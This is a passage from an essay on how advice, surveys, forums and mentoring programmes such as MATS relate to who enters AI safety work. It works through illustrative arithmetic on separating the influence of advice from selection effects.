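Soares wanted to save the world long before he opened Helm's course list. The list clearly determined which textbooks he bought, but it is much less clear that he took up this kind of work because of it. The same doubt applies to Turner's reading and to the people whom the programmer page discouraged. Online advice may have changed careers, or it may mostly have attracted people who were already heading the same way.

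### A forum where most readers like mathematics

Imagine a forum with 1,000 readers, of whom 800 already like mathematics and 200 prefer other subjects. If 2% of each group eventually go into AI safety, the field gains

800 × 2% = 16 mathematicians and 200 × 2% = 4 others

so 80% of the entrants are mathematicians. If nobody follows the forum's advice, the figure is 80% whether the regulars recommend mathematics, psychology or beekeeping.

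Now suppose the regulars recommend mathematics and the advice works, raising the mathematicians' rate to 3% and halving the others' rate to 1%. The field gains 24 mathematicians and 2 others, so 92% of the entrants are mathematicians. Someone who meets only these 26 people can't tell this forum from one whose readers were 92% mathematicians from the start and ignored the advice. They would also need to know about the readers who never entered the field.

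Kirchner and his co-author had this problem when they looked up the degrees of the Alignment Forum's most frequent posters. They had data on those posters, who correspond to the 26 people, but not on the larger group that corresponds to the 1,000.

### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

The most detailed evidence on what people believe influenced them comes from Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Between September and November 2020, it surveyed 217 people, most of whom were doing or interested in longtermist work, which aims to protect humanity's long-run future and includes AI safety. Eli Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy and its advisers mostly chose people they knew and expected to do a lot of good.

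Respondents first listed anything since their teens that had increased the good they could expect to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. They then picked the four most important factors. Rose judged that 45% to 50% of the resulting 867 answers were clearly linked to effective altruism (a movement that looks for ways to do the most good) or to neighbouring communities such as LessWrong. The other answers included "inherent altruism" and "my mom".

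About 38% of the answers named a particular person, organisation, piece of writing or meeting place. Rose also asked everyone to rate a fixed list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places, and divided up the credit in several ways:

| Kind of influence | Share of credit, leaving out individual people | Share of credit, including them (one measure only) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
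| Direct contact with particular people | not counted | about 30% |
| Books, blog posts and other writing | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Local groups, forums and other meeting places | 10–20% | about 10% |

The last column shows shares of the 38%, so writing and meeting places together make up roughly a tenth of all answers (0.38 × 0.25 ≈ 0.095). Direct contact with particular people makes up about 12%. This is the survey's closest measure of informal mentorship, because Rose counted conversations, advice and introductions but not reading someone's book. On this measure, some individuals had as much effect as whole organisations.

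Yudkowsky's writings were among the strongest influences on every kind of measure, while LessWrong, which Rose had asked respondents to treat separately, did well on only some. Respondents therefore credited essays that anyone could read alone more consistently than the forum where they could ask questions. They were also more likely to have negative feelings about LessWrong and similar communities than about the other items, even though some of these communities had helped them a great deal.

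People are not very good at judging what influenced them. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% had named an organisation, piece of writing or meeting place among their top four factors, but then, when shown a list, ranked one they hadn't named above it. Open Philanthropy came first or second when it was on the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when respondents had to think of it themselves. It was running the survey and could see who had written what, so Rose advises mostly ignoring its high rank.

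The survey also has little to do with SL4. Rose thinks most of the influences it recorded took place between 2015 and 2018. The survey also includes hardly anyone who started on this path and left it.

### When respondents first heard the ideas

Some of Rose's other results help to separate influence from selection. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose reports that 68% of respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with about 45% of Harvard undergraduates. If the respondents had come from a population with Harvard's mix of subjects, a student of these subjects would have to be

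(68/45) / (32/55) ≈ 2.6

times as likely as other students to end up in the survey. (The comparison is rough, because the 68% includes graduate study.)

The surplus of scientists is probably mostly a selection effect, rather than the result of years of blog posts recommending mathematics and programming. Rose found that the median respondent first encountered the ideas of effective altruism or related communities at 20, and only 27% had done so by 18. Most respondents must therefore have chosen their undergraduate subject before anyone in these communities could advise them on it, though advice could still have influenced what they studied afterwards.

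Many respondents thought earlier advice would have made a difference. On average, they said 16 would have been the best age to hear the ideas, and Rose writes that many wished they had known before university because it would have affected their choice of subject. These answers are hypothetical, and people now committed to a cause may overestimate how receptive they would have been at 16. Still, they suggest that advice is most able to change a career before someone has spent three years on a degree.

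Rose also noticed that 13 of the 217 had come across two of these communities separately, for example LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and only later learned that they were connected. He hadn't asked about this, so he expects the true number to be much higher. These people would probably have found some of the same ideas even if one of the two communities had never existed.

However, 36% of first encounters involved a friend, relative or someone else the respondent knew, and no individual was named more than twice. This suggests that the field did not recruit mainly through a few famous advisers. Even in these cases, credit is hard to assign. If a friend casually recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and the respondent then spent months on LessWrong, Rose credited the book, reasoning that anybody could have recommended it.

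The results of other surveys depend heavily on who was asked. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61% named it as the greatest influence on their careers. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which had about ten times as many respondents as Rose's, 15.2% of the people who got involved in effective altruism that year had been introduced to it through podcasts. Only about 2% of Rose's respondents mentioned a podcast, largely because most of them had got involved earlier.

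### Richard Ngo's four waves

Richard Ngo, a researcher who used to work at OpenAI, once thought that the early members of the field had been lucky to be right about AI when most academics were wrong. He now thinks they were simply good, and that the best thinkers are still disproportionately those who were there first. He divides the people who entered into four waves:

- The founders set up the first institutions and ideas before about 2015. They include Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Salamon, Hanson, Dai and Legg.
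- The "old guard", such as Christiano, Olah and Critch, joined or supported them in the same period.
- The "safety scalers" came between about 2015 and 2020, when the field became more professional and started recruiting in earnest. Ngo puts himself here, with Shah and Wentworth.
- The newcomers, such as Hobbhahn, have joined since then.

Ngo admits that the scheme is based on fuzzy intuitions and gossip. In an earlier talk, *How to change a changing world*, he counted three waves for effective altruism and AI safety together.

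Ngo therefore recommends aiming at the very best people and no longer softening the message for everyone else. In his view, people who need a softer message, or need to see respectable people involved first, will seldom think clearly about the subject. If he is right, advice to newcomers matters little, because the people worth having will come anyway. His own career is an awkward exception, since he says he needed a lot of such reassurance before he got involved, but he doesn't think his path would be easy to repeat.

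One person who agreed with him said that none of the people he most respected had needed any outreach, yet praised the Sequences as an intervention that still has benefits. Both can be true, because a reader who finds a long series of essays without help and finishes it is already unusual, but the essays may still change what that reader does next.

Another critic objected that picking out the best people in advance is expensive and unreliable, and that able people who lack confidence often give way to those who are misinformed. He had hosted about sixty people at some eight retreats in 2022 and 2023, and thought only two of the guests had a reasonable grasp of the main ideas in alignment. By that personal standard, most people who had joined the community hadn't absorbed its advice. He still favoured spreading the ideas widely, because doing so costs little.

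One person replied that about a dozen people who attended his college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. He called this social contagion, and took it as evidence that early entrants were lucky in their friends and hadn't worked everything out for themselves.

Chance can't explain why twelve students from the college went into AI safety. If the college had 500 students in those years, and one student in 500 across the university went into AI safety, the expected number would be one. The probability of twelve or more would be under one in a billion if each student decided independently. But the college might have already attracted similar people, perhaps because it was known for mathematics. The other colleges are a useful comparison because they belong to the same university, and they would be an excellent one if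 students were allocated to colleges at random.

If the commenter is right, this is evidence that people do change each other's careers, though much of the credit goes to friends down the corridor rather than strangers on a forum. The two influences are hard to separate, since one student who read LessWrong may have been enough to start the other eleven talking.

### Wei Dai and the smarter people

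Wei Dai, one of Ngo's founders, described in the discussion how advice might have changed his own career. In 1994, as a first-year college student, he read Vernor Vinge's science fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which made him worry that AI would one day take over. He assumed that plenty of smarter people would be working on AI safety, so he went into applied cryptography, which he saw as another way to make the world easier to defend.

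The Cypherpunks mailing list archives support Dai's account of when he read Vinge's novel and of his interest in cryptography. On 6 January 1995, Eric Hughes replied to Dai on the list and quoted his comment on the book, which was about codes and not about AI. Dai had written that nobody in Vinge's universe can know how much computing power their enemies have, so they can't trust any code that is secure only because breaking it would take too long.

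Dai lists the results on his home page, including PipeNet, a protocol for anonymous communication, and b-money, a design for digital cash that Bitcoin's inventor later cited. He also has a stake in a company that makes software for secure remote logins. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he started threads on Cypherpunks from 1994 to 1996, on Extropians from 1997, on SL4 from 2002 and on LessWrong from 2009. So he reached SL4 about eight years after the novel had worried him, and there he could see how few people were working on the problem.

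What he lacked in 1994 was a head count. Assume, as a rough model, that progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it. The next person then adds about 1/n, where n is the number already there:

1/1,000 = 0.001 if there are a thousand, but 1/10 = 0.1 if there are ten

A student who expects a thousand colleagues but would have only ten underestimates his importance by a factor of 100. None of the reading lists would have corrected this. One honest sentence about the size of the field could have, but in 1994 hardly anyone could have written it.

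Dai also pointed out that Yudkowsky had read Vinge as a teenager and had at first wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. Vinge's writing had led one reader towards defence and another towards acceleration, so its effect must have depended a good deal on the reader.

He was puzzled that nobody with an established reputation had founded the field. Cryptography and game theory owe much more to established researchers, and Vinge, a professor of computer science, seems to have stayed off the early mailing lists. Ngo replied that young outsiders usually start new fields because they have less to lose. This would itself be a strong selection effect, because for years the subject could attract only people who didn't mind how it looked to others.

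Some people liked the field's obscurity. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, Prometheus describes hating fashionable industries and being drawn to alignment because almost nobody had heard of it. He had planned to get involved since 2015 but had no technical background, so he took a degree in computer science in order to work on AI. The idea clearly changed his education. But alignment is no longer obscure, and it now attracts students who would have been put off by its obscurity.

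### Academic studies of the field's culture

Social scientists have started to study how the community recruits. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Ahmed, Jazwinska, Ahlawat and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: web forums and career advice (treated as one), forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruitment and research sustain each other, and that members carry the group's ideas into companies, universities and government.

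Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and decides on a career in reducing the risks of AI. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues consider this close to a path that real people take. They say the forums inform major decisions in the student's life, which is a stronger claim for online advice than Rose's figures support. But the student already cares about the ethics of technology, and is looking for like-minded people, before reading any of the advice. They aimed to describe one community in detail, and we can't learn from a description what such a student would have done without the forums.

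*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the study's observations about close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the danger that everyone ends up thinking alike. It proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders could check them. This should help whatever the cause of the uniformity. However, if members think alike because the same sort of person keeps joining, checking their papers won't bring in anybody different. Recruiters would have to look elsewhere, as Salamon did when she asked for people unlike the typical LessWrong member.

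### MATS and organised mentoring

Much of what newcomers once got from forum regulars now comes from organised programmes. MATS, where Nanda teaches, is a full-time, in-person programme that matches people early in their careers with established researchers. Unlike the people who answered Mak's question on SL4, these researchers have agreed to be mentors. According to Transformer, applications had grown about twentyfold in the three years to late 2025, and the programme was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, a machine-written page, puts the programme at more than 100 participants a year, with 78% of its alumni in alignment work.

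Even if the 78% is accurate, it doesn't measure what MATS does for people. Everyone who applies already wants to work on AI safety, and the programme picks the most promising few per cent, so its alumni could be impressive even if the programme did nothing for them. If 60% of the applicants it narrowly rejected also found work in AI safety, the programme's effect would be about 18 percentage points.

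One participant's testimony suggests that the format matters. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, someone who took part in the 2021–22 camp said that it had influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety, but that MATS had affected him more. He found this unsurprising because the camp is online and part-time. He also saw that format as an advantage, since it lets people find out whether the work suits them without giving up much else. A forum has the same advantage and requires even less commitment.

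Organised mentoring probably does more for each person it accepts, because weekly meetings let a mentor correct a bad plan before it wastes a year. A public post reaches people who would never apply, or who don't yet know there is anything to apply for. Neither is likely to suit everyone. When Rose asked how to attract more people like the respondents, 126 of them answered, and their suggestions were so varied that no single programme stood out.

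### Separating influence from selection

MATS could measure its own effect much better than SL4 could, because it knows which applicants it rejected. The mailing lists left no such record, but the dates in their archives allow a partial test. In 2013 the institute began asking for mathematicians instead of programmers. If its advice changed what people worked on, some existing forum members should have switched subjects soon afterwards, as Soares did. If it only attracted new people, the change should appear only among newcomers. The later turn towards machine learning is a worse test, because neural networks were improving so quickly that many programmers would have taken them up anyway, whereas nothing in the wider world was pushing programmers towards model theory.

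In individual cases, advice seems to have clearly affected what people studied and when they came forward. Soares worked through the first books on Helm's list, including one on category theory, a subject few programmers would choose unprompted. Sotala applied for a fellowship on the day he learned that he might be of use. The evidence that advice created their interest is much weaker.

The institute also came close to running an accidental experiment when it left some of the fellowship emails of 2009–10 unanswered, partly because of a spam filter, which didn't select applicants by talent. Comparing the later careers of those who got a reply with those who didn't would be a fairly good test of whether personal encouragement matters, but there were too few applicants. Suppose that ten of the first nineteen got replies, and that six of those ten entered the field, compared with two of the other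 nine. Even if replies made no difference, a gap at least that large in favour of the first group would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

A mentoring programme could set up this comparison deliberately by admitting its strongest applicants as usual, drawing lots among those it finds hard to rank, and asking everybody in the draw two years later what they were doing. If the true rates were 78% for those admitted in the draw and 60% for those turned away, about 100 people in each group would give the programme a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Getting replies from the people it had turned away would be the hard part.
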